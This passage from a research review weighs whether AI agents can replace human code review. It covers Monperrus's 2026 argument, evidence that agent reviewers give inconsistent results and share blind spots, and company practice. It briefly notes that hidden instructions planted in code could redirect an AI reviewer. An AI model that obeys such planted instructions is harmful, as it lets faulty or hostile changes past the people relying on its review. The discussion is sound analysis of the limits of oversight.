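The models that wrote the patches were released between 2024 and late 2025 and ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so current models may do better. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' objections. The result supports adding a review after the tests pass, particularly by a reviewer familiar with the project's conventions, but it doesn't show that an AI reviewer would find the problems the maintainers found.

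### Can agents replace human review?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can take over most code review, though people would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Monperrus says agents can find defects, enforce standards and explain changes to the team at lower cost than people, who spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review at large companies. Monperrus also sees having AI write the code and people approve it as a dead end, because reviewers can't keep up and start approving whatever looks plausible.

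The argument is strongest in its criticism of human review. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers rarely caught deep logical errors. The short human replies in the pull-request study also fit the prediction about careless approval. Practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described merging working code before anyone understood it, because review couldn't keep pace.

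But weak human review doesn't make agent review good enough. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench scores, and the maintainers' decisions show that those scores are a poor guide to whether a patch is ready to merge. The paper also calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning the same code gets the same review, but in Tessl's test Terra reproduced 71% of its findings on the same code and another model only 24%.

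Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and proposes requiring several agents to agree. That helps only if the agents make different mistakes, and those in the BOBA experiment often failed at the same requests. Someone could also hide instructions to the reviewer in the code, and Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this problem.

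A developer can also use an AI review when its verdict is wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Claude Haiku at a high effort setting accepted 28 faulty patches but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A developer reading the comments could have stopped those 16 patches, while an automatic gate that used only the verdict would have let them through.

Companies that run these systems have kept people involved. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't approve changes, and Cloudflare says its system is not yet a replacement for human review. It says the agents struggle to judge where a design is heading, check whether a change breaks other systems, and find bugs that depend on timing. Both companies have an interest in promoting AI review, which makes their caution more credible.

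The other objection is that code can be small, readable and apparently correct even though nobody can explain it or take responsibility for it, as *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) warns. Monperrus wants agents to write explanations when they merge a change. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) raises the concern that a plausible explanation may not give anyone a lasting understanding, and recommends that reviewers question the reasoning behind a change as well as its behaviour. Such questioning seems sensible for code that a team will have to maintain, but the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* did not track whether unexplained changes caused more problems later.

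Existing studies of AI-written pull requests are unlikely to settle the dispute. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that many of them use the same dataset but report opposite results on acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and repositories they include. A team can get more relevant evidence by starting with changes that are easy to undo, such as routine library updates with good tests. It could randomly send half of them to an agent alone and half to an agent and a person, then compare how many from each group it has to revert or repair over the next few months.
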